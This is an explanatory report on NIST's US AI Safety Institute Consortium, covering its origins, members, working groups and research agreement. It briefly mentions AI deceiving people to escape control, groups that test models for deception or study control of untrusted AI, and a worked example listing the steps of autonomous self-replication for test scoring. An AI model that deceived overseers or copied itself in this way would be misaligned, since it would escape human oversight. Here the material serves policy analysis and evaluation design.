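# The US AI Safety Institute Consortium: its members, its working groups and what became of it

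## What the consortium was and why NIST created it

The US AI Safety Institute Consortium was a group of outside organizations that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, assembled in 2023 and 2024 to help it write guidance on the risks of artificial intelligence. It launched in February 2024 with more than 200 members, went quiet in 2025, and has been called the NIST AI Consortium since May 2026. The first membership list, dated 7 February (NIST, 2024), includes OpenAI, Wells Fargo, the New York Public Library and a maker of hybrid seed, as well as a few groups that work mainly on the chance of an AI catastrophe. The consortium's history bears on how much say those groups had alongside industry, and on what was left of the consortium after the administration that founded it left office.

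### A standards agency and a presidential order

NIST, founded in 1901, works on measurement, including reference materials, test methods and technical standards. It had about 3,400 staff and a budget of slightly over $1.6 billion when it received the order on AI, according to Government Executive's *Can NIST get it all done?* (2024). NIST is not a regulator, so it cannot fine a company or keep a product off the market, and firms choose whether to follow its guidance. Its best-known text on AI, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, describes how an organization can find and manage the risks of its own systems.

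On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (2023). In section 4.1 he gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to produce new guidance. NIST was to write one companion to the risk framework for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) and another to its existing advice on secure software. It was to start work on benchmarks for AI capabilities that could cause harm, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity. It was also to write guidelines for red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) and help provide places to run such tests. Other sections added work on labeling AI-made content and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

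Much of this concerned what Biden called dual-use foundation models. These are large general-purpose models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. His three examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets, and escaping human control by deceiving people.

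NIST (2023) said its guidelines under the order would be "a voluntary resource". That was accurate, but the order also gave them some indirect force. Biden told the Commerce Secretary to make developers of dual-use foundation models report the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance, though they did not have to reach any particular score. Until NIST had written the guidance, companies were to report any tests they had run on a few named dangers, including biological weapons and self-replication. Biden also told the Secretary of Homeland Security to incorporate the risk framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and told agencies to then take steps towards making suitable parts of those guidelines mandatory. Anyone who influenced NIST's guidance on red-teaming could therefore influence what the government learned about the most powerful models while the order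 was in force.

### Why NIST wanted outside help

The usual explanation for why NIST created the consortium is that it was short of money, and this is partly right. Varun Krovi of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a group concerned with AI catastrophe, told Government Executive that NIST's funding figures "pale in comparison to the responsibilities delegated to the agency". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025) puts the new AI Safety Institute's funding at $10 million in fiscal 2024, when NIST's whole budget fell by more than 10 percent. In May 2024 the agency's director, Laurie Locascio, spoke of "cutting to the bone", according to FedScoop's *NIST would 'have to consider' workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* (2024).

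NIST's budget summary, *FY 2025*, shows the total falling from $1,627 million to $1,460 million, but most of the cut fell on buildings, and research and development lost less than 4 percent. The cut also came too late to explain why NIST founded the consortium. When NIST called for members in November 2023, it knew it had a long list of deadlines and no new money yet, and in January 2024 four senators were still asking their colleagues for the institute's $10 million.

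Industry and safety groups both wanted Congress to fund NIST's AI work in full. More than 80 organizations signed a letter urging this in April 2024. They included the Federation of American Scientists, the Center for AI Safety, the consumer group Public Knowledge, trade associations and research laboratories.

NIST also lacked knowledge of the most capable models. Private companies had built them, and NIST could not develop tests for such systems without people who had worked on them. In its call for collaborators, NIST (2023) wrote that it would "rely heavily on engagement with industry and relevant stakeholders". An official also said that "No one organization knows the 'answer'" in remarks that NIST posted as *U.S. AI Safety Institute (USAISI) Workshop on Collaboration*.

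NIST was also used to working through consortia. *A USAISI Workshop*, a set of slides by Tabassi and Taylor, two of the agency's senior AI officials, cites four earlier ones, all in biology, including a group that produces reference human genomes and another on gene editing. These were partnerships on what the slides call "pre-competitive challenges", meaning measurement problems that rival firms are content to solve together. AI safety may not be a problem of that kind, because a benchmark for dangerous capabilities could count against a particular company's model, whereas no company's product is at stake in a reference genome.

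### The institute and the consortium

The consortium was a body of outside organizations, and the AI Safety Institute was a unit of government staff inside NIST. People often confuse the two because their names are similar. Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute on 1 November 2023, around the time of a summit on AI safety in Britain. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, described its plan in June 2024, in slides that are in the same file as Tabassi (2024), *AI Innovation Lab*. The institute would test advanced models directly, starting with capabilities that could threaten national security, and would also write guidance and do research. Joining the consortium did not make members' employees government staff or give members a part in the institute's own testing.

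NIST described the consortium's relationship to the institute in different ways. In November 2023 it called the consortium "a core element" of the institute. In Tabassi and Taylor's slides, the consortium was one of three pillars, alongside research and implementation. At the launch, NIST (2024) described it as "housed under" the institute, while in Kelly's slides the institute was "supported by" the consortium. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, but the consortium kept "safety" in its name for almost another year.

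Other parts of NIST also worked on the order. According to NIST's *Carrying Out Executive Order 14110 on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024), the AI Innovation Lab coordinated most of the guidance, including the generative AI companion to the risk framework. The same sheet lists a draft on managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models as the institute's contribution. A third unit handled DNA screening. A consortium member's advice might have gone to any of these offices, which makes its influence harder to trace. *Commerce Department Launches Cross-Sector Consortium on AI Safety* (2024), from the law firm Mintz, called it premature to assume that the institute or the consortium alone would carry out the order.

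### The notice of 2 November 2023

NIST founded the consortium through a Federal Register notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023). Its stated purpose was to build a "new measurement science" for AI, meaning proven, scalable techniques and metrics that would help people develop and use AI safely, "particularly for the most advanced AI systems". Members would hold discussions, share information, run joint research projects, and help evaluate test systems and prototypes.

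NIST asked for expertise in 17 fields. AI safety was one and red-teaming another; the rest ran from metrology (the science of measurement) and fairness to psychometrics and economic analysis. Members could also bring models, data, computing infrastructure or a room to meet in. The agency then gave the consortium nine tasks:

1. Develop guidelines, tools and best practices to help industry standards for safe AI evolve.
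2. Write guidance and benchmarks for finding out what AI systems can do, above all where their abilities could cause harm.
3. Develop secure-development practices for generative AI, with special attention to dual-use foundation models.
4. Develop testing environments and make sure they are available.
5. Develop guidance and methods for red-teaming and for machine learning that protects privacy.
6. Produce guidance and tools for checking that digital content is genuine.
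7. Set out the skills that AI workers need, with criteria for them.
8. Study how people make sense of AI and deal with it in different settings.
9. Develop guidance on how the various parties along an AI system's life depend on one another.

The second task is closest to the work of groups concerned with catastrophe. Its wording in the notice almost exactly follows section 4.1 of Biden's executive order, except that NIST dropped "auditing" and the two examples, cybersecurity and biosecurity. NIST may have cut them only for brevity. Loss of human control appears in the nine tasks only through the definition of a dual-use foundation model.

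Any organization with something to contribute could apply by sending a letter that described its intended role, its expertise and what it would provide. NIST would choose among complete letters "on a first come, first served basis" and have each member sign the same research contract. NIST reserved no places for any sector, so the mix of members would depend largely on who applied.

Two weeks later, on 17 November, NIST held a half-day workshop at the Commerce Department for prospective members. The agenda, in NIST's *A USAISI Workshop* (2023), lists a panel with speakers from the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Allen Institute for AI and Carnegie Mellon University. The panel included no catastrophic-risk group, though it included no large AI company either. A 45-minute session followed on working groups, the smaller bodies that would do the consortium's work. NIST proposed four, on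 generative AI, synthetic content, evaluating AI capabilities, and society and technology. By June 2024 Tabassi was listing five. Red-teaming had been separated from capability evaluation, a group on safety and security had been added, and society and technology was no longer listed. At the workshop, NIST also softened the notice's promise that the consortium's work "will be open and transparent", adding "where possible" on a slide.

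### Which members count as catastrophic-risk organizations

In this report, a catastrophic-risk organization is a group whose main work is on AI risks of mass harm or loss of human control. Biden's three examples of dual-use dangers are a fair standard for judging which risks qualify, since nobody wrote them with the membership list in mind. Clear cases on the first membership list are METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities and behavior, and the Center for AI Safety.

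Several other kinds of nonprofit were members, and grouping them all as "civil society" would hide their differences. The AFL-CIO Technology Institute represents labor, the Electronic Privacy Information Center advocates for privacy, and the National Fair Housing Alliance advocates for people who face housing discrimination. They mostly care about different AI harms. Think tanks such as the Center for a New American Security study AI among many other subjects. Trade associations such as BSA | The Software Alliance represent companies. AI developers count as industry, even those that employ many safety researchers, such as Anthropic, because NIST's guidance would apply to their own products.

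In most borderline cases, an organization counts as a catastrophic-risk organization if most of its work concerns the dangers on Biden's list and it doesn't answer to the companies whose models the guidance covers. RAND, a large policy research institute, also works on defense, health and education, so it is a general think tank even if its AI staff work on those dangers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is one too, because it studies a broad range of technology policy. Gladstone AI is a private firm, but it counts as a catastrophic-risk organization because its main business is extreme risks from advanced AI. The Frontier Model Forum works on much the same dangers, but it is an industry body because large AI developers founded it and fund it. Others could reasonably classify these organizations differently. Counting RAND, CSET and the Forum as catastrophic-risk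 organizations would reclassify three names on a list of more than 200.

### A seat, a vote and an effect

A member can have a say in such a body in three ways, and one does not guarantee another. Membership gives it a seat, so it can attend, hear what NIST is planning and offer comments. It may also have a vote or veto, which lets it help decide a matter or block it. Finally, its contributions can change what NIST publishes.

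Membership lists show who had a seat, and the contract shows who could vote. An organization's influence is much harder to establish, partly because it did not need a seat to have any. NIST also invited comments from the public on its testing and red-teaming work until 2 February 2024, so a passage that matches a member's known views may not have come from the consortium. NIST offered only seats in the notice. It did not mention votes, and it warned that it "cannot guarantee that all submissions will be utilized".

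### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- **January 2023:** NIST releases the AI Risk Management Framework.
- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **1 November 2023:** Harris and Raimondo announce the AI Safety Institute.
- **2 November 2023:** NIST publishes the notice founding the consortium.
- **17 November 2023:** NIST holds the workshop for prospective members.
- **January 2024:** The consortium's work begins, by the later account in NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*.
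- **7 February 2024:** Raimondo names Elizabeth Kelly director of the institute.
- **8 February 2024:** Raimondo launches the consortium with more than 200 members.
- **April 2024:** NIST puts out its first drafts under the order for public comment.
- **26 July 2024:** The order's 270-day deadline falls.
- **January 2025:** President Donald Trump rescinds the order; the institute survives, as Fortune (2025) noted.
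- **19 February 2025:** Axios and Bloomberg report plans to fire as many as 500 NIST staff.
- **June 2025:** The institute becomes CAISI.
- **July 2025:** The Trump administration recommends a role for the consortium in its AI Action Plan, according to FedScoop.
- **29 May 2026:** NIST renames the consortium, announces six task groups and calls for new members.
- **August 2026:** The month in which NIST expected activities to resume "in earnest".
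- **20 October 2026:** NIST updates the application page, which now invites members to help build a measurement science for "super intelligence".

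## The first members: who applied and who was chosen

NIST received more than 600 letters of interest in joining the consortium between 2 November 2023 and 15 January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). The membership list of 7 February had 225 entries, so most of the letters had not led to membership by the launch.

### How NIST chose

Organizations applied by letter, which they could send by web form, email or post. NIST initially asked for letters by 2 December but accepted them for another six weeks.

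The founding notice set a first-come, first-served rule, which taken literally would have made selection depend on the date of each letter. NIST also wrote that work would start once it had enough signed letters "to address all the necessary components and capabilities", which suggests that someone at the agency was checking what each applicant could add. The notice has no rule for cases where these two tests conflict, such as a tenth bank applying before the first biosecurity group.

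Very little is known about the applicants NIST turned away. In its FAQ, the agency promised to tell each applicant whether it had been "selected or declined", but it gave no names or reasons. Crouse (2024), in *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium*, reported that NIST chose 200 members from more than 600 interested organizations, but the process was probably less selective than those figures suggest. Some of the 600 may be separate letters from the same organization, since the University of Oklahoma and the University at Buffalo each have two units on the list, and those units may well have written separately. NIST also had not necessarily refused everyone who was missing in February, since it said that organizations with a letter already on file were still eligible.

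Crouse noted one absence, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from AI and other technologies. She called it "an interesting omission" but did not say whether the institute had applied. The institute joined later and is on NIST's list of October 2026.

### Provisional members and later arrivals

The February list labels five organizations "provisional member": the AFL-CIO Technology Institute (the only union body on the list), the Coalition for Health AI, Lucid Privacy Group, Stability AI and Thomson Reuters. NIST did not define the label on the list. These five had probably not yet signed the research contract NIST required of every member when the consortium launched, since a large organization's lawyers can take weeks to review one.

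A case at the University of Illinois gives some support to this reading. One of the university's engineering groups joined as a provisional member on 8 February, according to Newswise's *Information and Intelligence Group Announces Participation in Department of Commerce Consortium*, and announced its participation later. The group is not on the list dated one day earlier, even as a provisional member. Queen Mary University of London and UNC Charlotte also announced that they had joined, and neither is on that list. The February list is best read as a record made while organizations were still joining.

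By December 2024 the consortium had more than 290 members, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, which describes the meeting at the University of Maryland. Werner (2024), in *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST’s AI Safety Institute*, wrote that representatives from 280 organizations attended. He dated the meeting to 3 December, and NIST dated it to 7 December. In May 2026 NIST put the membership at more than 280. It's not clear whether a few members had left by then or the number was rounded differently.

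NIST was still closed to new members at the time of the December meeting, so the 70 or so it had added since February probably came from the original letters. If so, NIST eventually accepted nearly half of the letters it received, rather than the third that the launch coverage suggested.

### Counting the February list

NIST listed the members alphabetically rather than by type. The list has 225 entries but 222 organizations. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes public tests of AI systems, appears twice, and the University of Oklahoma and the University at Buffalo each have two units listed.

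The count below puts each organization in one group, based on its main activity in early 2024. AI developers are companies or other organizations that train their own large general-purpose language models. Trade associations include any body whose members are mostly companies. Rights and labor groups campaign for workers, minorities or users of technology, and think tanks mainly do policy research. The last group is for nonprofits that fit nowhere else.

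| Group | Members | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 18 | 8% | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Other companies | 100 | 45% | Deere, Pfizer, Visa |
| Trade associations | 14 | 6% | BSA, National Retail Federation |
| Universities | 35 | 16% | Carnegie Mellon, Princeton |
| Catastrophic-risk organizations | 9 | 4% | METR, Redwood Research |
| Rights and labor groups | 10 | 5% | UnidosUS, Electronic Privacy Information Center |
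| Think tanks | 8 | 4% | RAND, Data & Society |
| Government | 3 | 1% | State of Kansas |
| Other nonprofits | 25 | 11% | Cleveland Clinic, New York Public Library |
| Total | 222 | 100% | |

The first three rows make up industry in a broad sense, with 132 members, or 59 percent. They include trade associations and two nonprofit laboratories counted as developers, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI. Without these groups, industry had 116 members, or 52 percent. Companies therefore had a majority on any reasonable count, though a narrow one on the strictest.

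The other 16 developers are Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, Databricks, Google, Hugging Face, IBM, Imbue, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Salesforce and Stability AI. A different rule for who counts as a developer would reclassify a few companies. Adobe counts here as an ordinary company although it makes image generators, and so does GitHub, which Microsoft owns but NIST listed separately.

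Most of the industry members did not build advanced AI. Ten of the 100 other companies were banks, card networks or investment firms, one more than the number of catastrophic-risk organizations. The Big Four accounting firms all joined, as did defense contractors, drug makers and the law firm DLA Piper. Many of these would encounter NIST's guidance as buyers of AI, and a bank that buys a model has reason to want the seller to test it properly.

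At least seven others, including BABL AI, Credo AI and Robust Intelligence, sell audits, testing or tools for managing AI risk. Stricter standards would probably bring them customers. Counting them with OpenAI as "industry" describes the membership fairly, but it is a poor guide to what the companies would have argued for.

The three government members were the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services and technology departments from California and Kansas. NIST had also promised to work with organizations from "like-minded nations", and a few members were foreign, including Cohere, from Canada.

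### The catastrophic-risk organizations

Eight of the nine are nonprofits:

- **Apollo Research** tests models for deception and for the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend.
- **The Center for AI Safety** does research on AI risk and tries to draw public attention to it.
- **The Centre for the Governance of AI**, in Britain, studies how governments and companies should handle advanced AI.
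- **FAR AI** does technical research on making AI systems robust and trustworthy.
- **METR**, formerly ARC Evals, measures what models can do when they act on their own.
- **Redwood Research** develops ways to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their operators.
- **SaferAI**, in France, works on risk management for AI developers.
- **SecureBio** works on preventing engineered pandemics, including the question of how far AI could help someone cause one.

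The ninth, Gladstone AI, is a private firm. The nine together made up about 4 percent of the membership, and so did the eight nonprofits alone.

A wide count adds members that work on the same dangers without making them their main business, or that do so on behalf of industry. There are eight plausible candidates:

- five think tanks: RAND, Georgetown's CSET, the Center for a New American Security, the Federation of American Scientists and the Institute for Progress
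- CivAI, a nonprofit that builds demonstrations of what AI can do in the wrong hands
- Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy known for its work on biosecurity
- the Frontier Model Forum

The Federation of American Scientists is one member that is hard to classify. Scientists founded it in 1945 in response to the atomic bomb, which gives it a stronger historical connection to catastrophe than any other group on the list, but today it also works on electric trucks and extreme heat.

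Adding all eight brings the total to 17 members, or 8 percent, almost double the share on the narrow count. Even then, these organizations numbered one fewer than the AI developers, and industry members (now without Gryphon and the Forum) outnumbered them by more than seven to one. On the narrow count, the ratio is nearly fifteen to one.

The ratio of AI developers to catastrophic-risk organizations may be more telling, though. It was two to one on the narrow count, and developers had the most at stake of any members in guidance on dangerous capabilities. Nine members was also a good turnout for what was then a very small field. The nine included several of the few groups anywhere that had tested advanced models for dangerous behavior, experience that NIST needed and most other members lacked.

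### What members said they wanted

Most public statements on joining contain little information. The Responsible AI Institute, UNC Charlotte, the University of Illinois group and SIIA, a software trade association, all announced that they had joined "more than 200 of the nation's leading artificial intelligence (AI) stakeholders", presumably working from a common template. Queen Mary, a British university, used the same phrase without "the nation's".

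Apollo Research was much more specific in *Our Work Advancing Scientific Understanding To Foster An Effective International Evaluation Ecosystem* (2024). It said it would join every working group except the one on synthetic content: risk management for generative AI, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. It said it was joining because standards are "an effective lever" on national and international rules for AI.

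In the same post, Apollo lists the requests it made to NIST when the agency asked for public comments. That process was separate from the consortium, but the requests show what Apollo hoped the guidance would contain. It wanted evaluators to follow ordinary scientific practice by setting out in advance how harm might come about, varying their experiments to see whether a result holds up, and letting other researchers examine the methods as far as is safe. It also wanted more research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, so that testers would not have to rely only on the model's outward behavior.

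Other requests went further. Apollo asked the government to make companies collect data on incidents and harms once their systems were in use, with an agency such as the AI Safety Institute in charge. Reviewers could then go back to the tests that a harmful system had passed and work out what they had missed. This is sensible, because otherwise nobody learns whether an evaluation was any good. But *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) notes that the institute had no regulatory powers. The institute therefore could not have forced companies to hand over such data, whatever influence members had inside the consortium.

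Apollo also had an interest in what it recommended. It called for independent evaluations, which it carries out, and standards for evaluators, which would apply to it.

Companies mostly spoke of common standards. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that industry, government and civil society had to work together to develop them. Cisco's Nicole Isaac asked for a "holistic, simplified approach", probably because a company that sells in many markets would rather deal with one set of expectations than with several. NVIDIA said it was joining as part of its effort to advance safe and trustworthy AI, according to The Fast Mode's *NVIDIA Joins Newly Launched Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*. The plan for a measurement science suited the business of BABL AI, an auditing firm. Its head, Shea Brown, welcomed the plan because it matched the firm's mission, as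 AIwire (2024) reported.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, wrote in terms that a safety group could have used. Its *FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member* expresses the hope that advanced systems will be "safe and aligned with human values". In *FAS joins US AI Safety Institute Research Consortium* (2024), Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists also wanted systems that were "reliable and aligned with human values". Neither statement addresses how much testing that requires or who should do it, so the two organizations could still have disagreed on those questions.

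In its founding notice, NIST asked for expertise in fairness and workforce skills, which probably attracted rights and labor groups. A fair-housing or civil-rights group could also have hoped to join the proposed working group on society and technology, which was no longer on the list by June 2024. By contrast, capability evaluation and red-teaming, the two subjects that catastrophic-risk organizations cared about most, each had a working group.

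### The argument over industry's numbers

The objection to the membership is that NIST was writing guidance on how companies should test and secure their AI, and most of the organizations it asked for help were companies. Even if each of them behaved honestly, a group in which three in five members come from industry may settle on what industry finds practical.

Researchers raised similar worries about related bodies. Araujo and colleagues reported criticism that the first AI safety institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, had a relationship with industry that was productive but might affect their impartiality. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warns that admitting AI companies to that network could cause "real or perceived industry capture". It suggests admitting them only as observers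 and limiting their role to particular working groups. In NIST's consortium, companies joined on the same terms as all other members.

The AI Safety Institute's small size makes the concern somewhat stronger. Araujo and colleagues put its staff at around a dozen in October 2024, when the consortium had well over 200 members. A small staff can check less of what it is told, especially about models that only their developers know well. But other NIST offices shared the work, so the imbalance was less extreme than it looks from those two numbers.

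NIST answered that it had long experience in bringing different interests together. In the *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Press Briefing*, the agency's director, Laurie Locascio, said it had learned how to make sure that "all voices are heard". She added that working in the open helps to "increase buy-in", so that more organizations put the guidance into practice. The second argument is better, because companies are more likely to adopt voluntary guidance that they helped to write. They also have bargaining power, since they can ignore advice they dislike.

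The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, was even more direct about wanting industry inside. Its launch release quoted White House deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed on getting government, business and universities "rowing in the same direction". Tech Monitor saw the consortium as part of a broader Biden policy of seeking consensus between academia and the large technology companies before regulating. If so, the consortium needed more than a few companies to be useful.

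Any organization could send a letter, and most nonprofits could afford the annual fee of $1,000, which VentureBeat reported at the launch, so defenders could also say that nobody kept the other side out. But staff time was a bigger obstacle than the fee. A large company can assign someone from its policy department to follow a federal working group for a year, while a nonprofit with 15 employees has to take that person off research.

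Open entry is also an incomplete defense because NIST chose among the applicants. Its choices favored companies if only half the letters came from them, but favored everyone else if nine in ten did. The names of the applicants it declined would show which was the case. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties had already criticized NIST for a lack of transparency, as VentureBeat noted, though their letter concerned planned research grants connected with the institute, not membership.

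The strongest reply is that numbers mattered little because members had no votes. A hundred companies could not outvote nine safety groups, and NIST was free to prefer one well-supported comment to fifty weak ones. On a technical question such as how to test a model for deception, Apollo Research might have influenced NIST more than all ten financial firms together.

Numbers can still matter without votes, because they affect who speaks in meetings, who volunteers to write the first draft and which concerns the staff hear repeatedly. Apollo, a small group, was planning to cover four working groups at once, but it was not relying on them alone. On the same visit to the United States, it led a session on deceptive AI at a RAND event attended by government officials, spoke at a Center for a New American Security forum and joined a workshop at Scale AI about which evaluations were still missing.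 All three hosts were consortium members, but Apollo could have met them without joining.

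## The agreement every member signed

To join the consortium, an organization had to sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), the contract that federal laboratories use for joint research with outside partners. NIST's template, dated December 2023, set a term running to January 2029. Every member signed the same terms, so a nonprofit with a dozen employees had the same rights on paper as Microsoft. The one exception was for organizations that could not legally sign a CRADA, which NIST said it might admit under a separate agreement.

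NIST's consortia commonly use the same terms for every member. NIST told prospective members of its genome editing consortium that all participants would sign the same agreement, and it requires all members of a cybersecurity consortium to adopt the same amendments. Uniform terms spare NIST from negotiating separately with each member's lawyers and stop large companies from bargaining for privileges, but they leave NIST little room to offer a small group extra help.

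### Fees, contributions and working groups

Clause 3.5 required each member to pay $1,000 a year and make an intellectual contribution. The fee was low by NIST's standards. Joining the genome editing consortium cost $20,000, or support of equal value, in 2018, and NIST (2024) announced a rise to $25,000 a year from January 2026. If all 222 organizations on the February list had paid, NIST would have received $222,000 a year, about 2 percent of the AI Safety Institute's $10 million, so no member could have gained much influence by paying or by threatening to stop.

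In the founding notice, NIST asked for contributions of expertise, data, products "and/or" models, so a developer could offer an expert's time without sharing its models.

NIST could not use the agreement to pay members for their time, because the U.S. Code allows a laboratory in a CRADA to provide staff, services, equipment and facilities to its outside partners, but not money. The same law requires laboratory directors to give small businesses special consideration when they choose partners, which might help a small firm join but would not reduce its workload afterwards.

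Clause 3.6 covered the assignment of members to the five working groups, but in practice members seem to have had a good deal of choice. Apollo Research planned to join four groups, and the LF AI & Data Foundation, an open-source software organization, reported that people from its generative AI community had joined all five. Contributing to a group was harder than joining it, especially for a member with few staff.

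### Who made the decisions

Each working group was to have a steering committee of NIST staff and members they had chosen. Under clause 3.7, the consortium manager, a NIST official, had "final authority in all decisions", so the manager could reject a plan that a committee recommended.

The manager's authority was ordinary. NIST described it in the same words in the agreement for another consortium, where the steering committee's job was to help the manager plan and coordinate research. NIST filled the committees in a less usual way. For two of its other consortia, it used the same clause, which provided for a steering committee with at least one representative of every member. The genome editing consortium advertised its committee seat as a benefit of membership.

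NIST had a practical reason for this change, since a committee with more than 200 members could hardly have steered anything. But it removed a protection that small members have in other NIST consortia, where they can count on attending when the committee discusses the research plan. In the AI consortium, whether they attended depended on NIST's staff. The staff could have used clause 3.7 to correct the imbalance in the membership, for example by putting METR, a university and a privacy group on a committee with two companies. They could also have chosen mostly companies, on the grounds that companies knew the models best.

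### Open work and confidential discussions

NIST promised in the founding notice that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", and it kept those words in its FAQ when it updated the page in June 2025. But under the agreement, members had to keep the work confidential until NIST published it. On a plain reading, a member could not circulate a draft benchmark to get outside opinions, or tell a journalist that NIST had dropped one of its proposals.

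The promise and the clause are compatible only in a limited sense of "open". Any organization could apply, and the public could read what NIST published. NIST also invited public comment on its first drafts in April 2024, but outsiders could not follow the discussion that had produced them.

Some confidentiality was justified. A detailed discussion of how to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon could help someone make one. Engineers are also more likely to describe their company's failures if competitors cannot repeat what they say. But confidentiality made NIST's decisions harder to check. If NIST had weakened a test after developers complained, outsiders would probably not have known, and the safety groups that saw it happen could not have told them before publication. Confidentiality also makes the members' influence hard to trace now, because a published guideline does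 not show who argued for what.

Clause 4.5 gave members 30 days to review material before publication, but only for proprietary information, such as trade secrets. A member could ask NIST to remove a confidential detail about its product, but could not use the review to delay a benchmark it considered badly designed or to add a dissenting statement. NIST might still have listened to such an objection, though the clause did not require it to.

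Federal law allows more secrecy than this. Under the U.S. Code, a laboratory can keep results of joint research confidential for up to five years, and exempt them from the Freedom of Information Act, if they would have counted as trade secrets or confidential business information had a company supplied them. A guideline meant for general use would be of little value if kept confidential, but test data from a company's model might qualify for this protection.

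### Limits on the work

Clause 4.6 excluded national-security testing of specific models from the consortium's work, though members could still help develop methods for measuring dangerous abilities. This probably suited both NIST and the developers. Such a test could involve classified information or an unfixed flaw, and sharing either with 200 organizations, many of them competitors, would have been reckless.

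The exclusion mattered most to members such as METR and Apollo Research, because giving general advice on method used only part of their experience. People who run an evaluation often discover that the model misunderstood the task, or that a better prompt doubles its score. Members who never saw the government's results could not learn such things from them.

Under clause 5.1, inventions made in the consortium's work went into the public domain, so no member could patent a jointly developed testing method and charge the others for it. Members gave up substantial rights by agreeing to this. Under the U.S. Code, a partner in a CRADA can normally keep title to what its own employees invent, and the laboratory must offer it an option on exclusive rights to inventions that federal employees make under the agreement. The clause made sense for guidance that NIST wanted everyone to use. A developer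 whose business was selling models lost little by it, but a firm that sold AI testing might have been giving away part of its product.

Although the agreement ran for a long time, it did not guarantee members the terms they had accepted in 2023. Under clause 6.1, NIST could end the membership of any organization that did not sign an amendment, so a member that disliked new terms could only argue with NIST or leave. NIST rewrote the agreement in 2025 and again in 2026, when it told existing members that they need not reapply but had to sign the changes. The 2026 amendment also restricted what members may say publicly about the consortium.

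### An example: two tests for autonomous replication

To see how these clauses would work together, suppose that a 15-employee evaluation group and a large AI developer both join the working group on capability evaluation. Each proposes a test for autonomous replication, an AI system's ability to copy itself onto other computers and keep running there without human help.

Both tests have the same five steps. The model must obtain money, rent a server, copy its own files there, start the copy, and keep the copy running. The small group wants to score each step separately. The developer wants to count only complete runs, because a model that fails at any step has not replicated.

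This choice would greatly affect the results. If a model succeeds at each step half the time, and success at one step does not affect the next, it completes all five in about 3 percent of attempts (0.5⁵). The small group would report 50 percent on every step, while the developer would report 3 percent overall. If the model improved to 80 percent on each step, the share of complete runs would rise to 33 percent (0.8⁵). Scoring each step gives earlier warning, but complete runs are closer to the danger itself, so NIST could reasonably prefer either method or ask for both.

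The two members have signed the same contract and paid the same fee. Each can put its proposal to the working group, and neither has a right to a place on the steering committee. But the developer might send an evaluation specialist, a security engineer and someone from its policy department to the meetings, while the small group sends one researcher, who also has to run its other projects. If NIST asks for a written draft by the end of the month, the developer will find it easier to volunteer.

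Then NIST asks for evidence that the tests work. The developer can try both tests on its newest unreleased model, including a version without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. The small group may only have paid access to public models, which might refuse the task. Clause 3.5 does not help the small group, since the developer can make its intellectual contribution without sharing a model.

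Money also matters at this stage. With a success rate of 3 percent, a tester needs about 95 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a complete run. Each attempt could take hours of computing and a rented server. The developer can pay for several hundred attempts from its ordinary research budget, but the small group might have to stop after 20 and would then probably see no complete runs.

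The developer therefore brings much better data, but its test isn't necessarily better, and the manager might well suspect that a company would prefer a method that makes its models look safe. The small group has no product to protect, and it may have tested models from several companies, while the developer knows only its own. Under clause 3.7 the manager can adopt the small group's method even if every company in the working group objects, including the developer, or choose the developer's method without persuading the safety groups.

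Suppose the manager chooses to count only complete runs. Both members get 30 days to check the draft for proprietary information. This right matters more to the developer, because the draft may contain results from its model, and removing them could leave readers with less evidence for judging the method. The small group can still tell the manager that the test will miss early warning signs, but it cannot stop publication. The group must also keep the disagreement confidential until NIST publishes.

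The same rule would bind the developer if it lost, but it could still use its preferred test on its own models because NIST's guidance was voluntary. The small group's method would have little effect unless NIST adopted it or companies gave the group access. If the government later used the chosen test on the developer's model for national-security purposes, clause 4.6 would place that work outside the consortium, and membership would not entitle the small group to take part.

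### Whether any member had a vote

The agreement gave no member a formal vote. A steering committee could have voted, but the result would not have bound the manager. Even if every member of a working group had agreed on a text, NIST could have published a different one.

The closest thing to a veto was a member's power to protect its own trade secrets. The U.S. Code forbids disclosure of trade secrets that a laboratory obtains from a CRADA partner. This protection could keep a number or a technical detail out of a NIST document, and might make an example unusable, but a member could not use it to block a recommendation just because it disliked the recommendation.

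A member could not block an amendment by refusing it, since NIST could remove that member and continue with the others. Leaving could have had more effect. NIST needed the developers' knowledge of their models, so the departure of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together would have been a serious loss. Few other members had as much bargaining power. METR and Apollo Research may have had a little, because hardly anyone else could do their work, but most small nonprofits would have been easy to replace.

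### How a consensus standards body works

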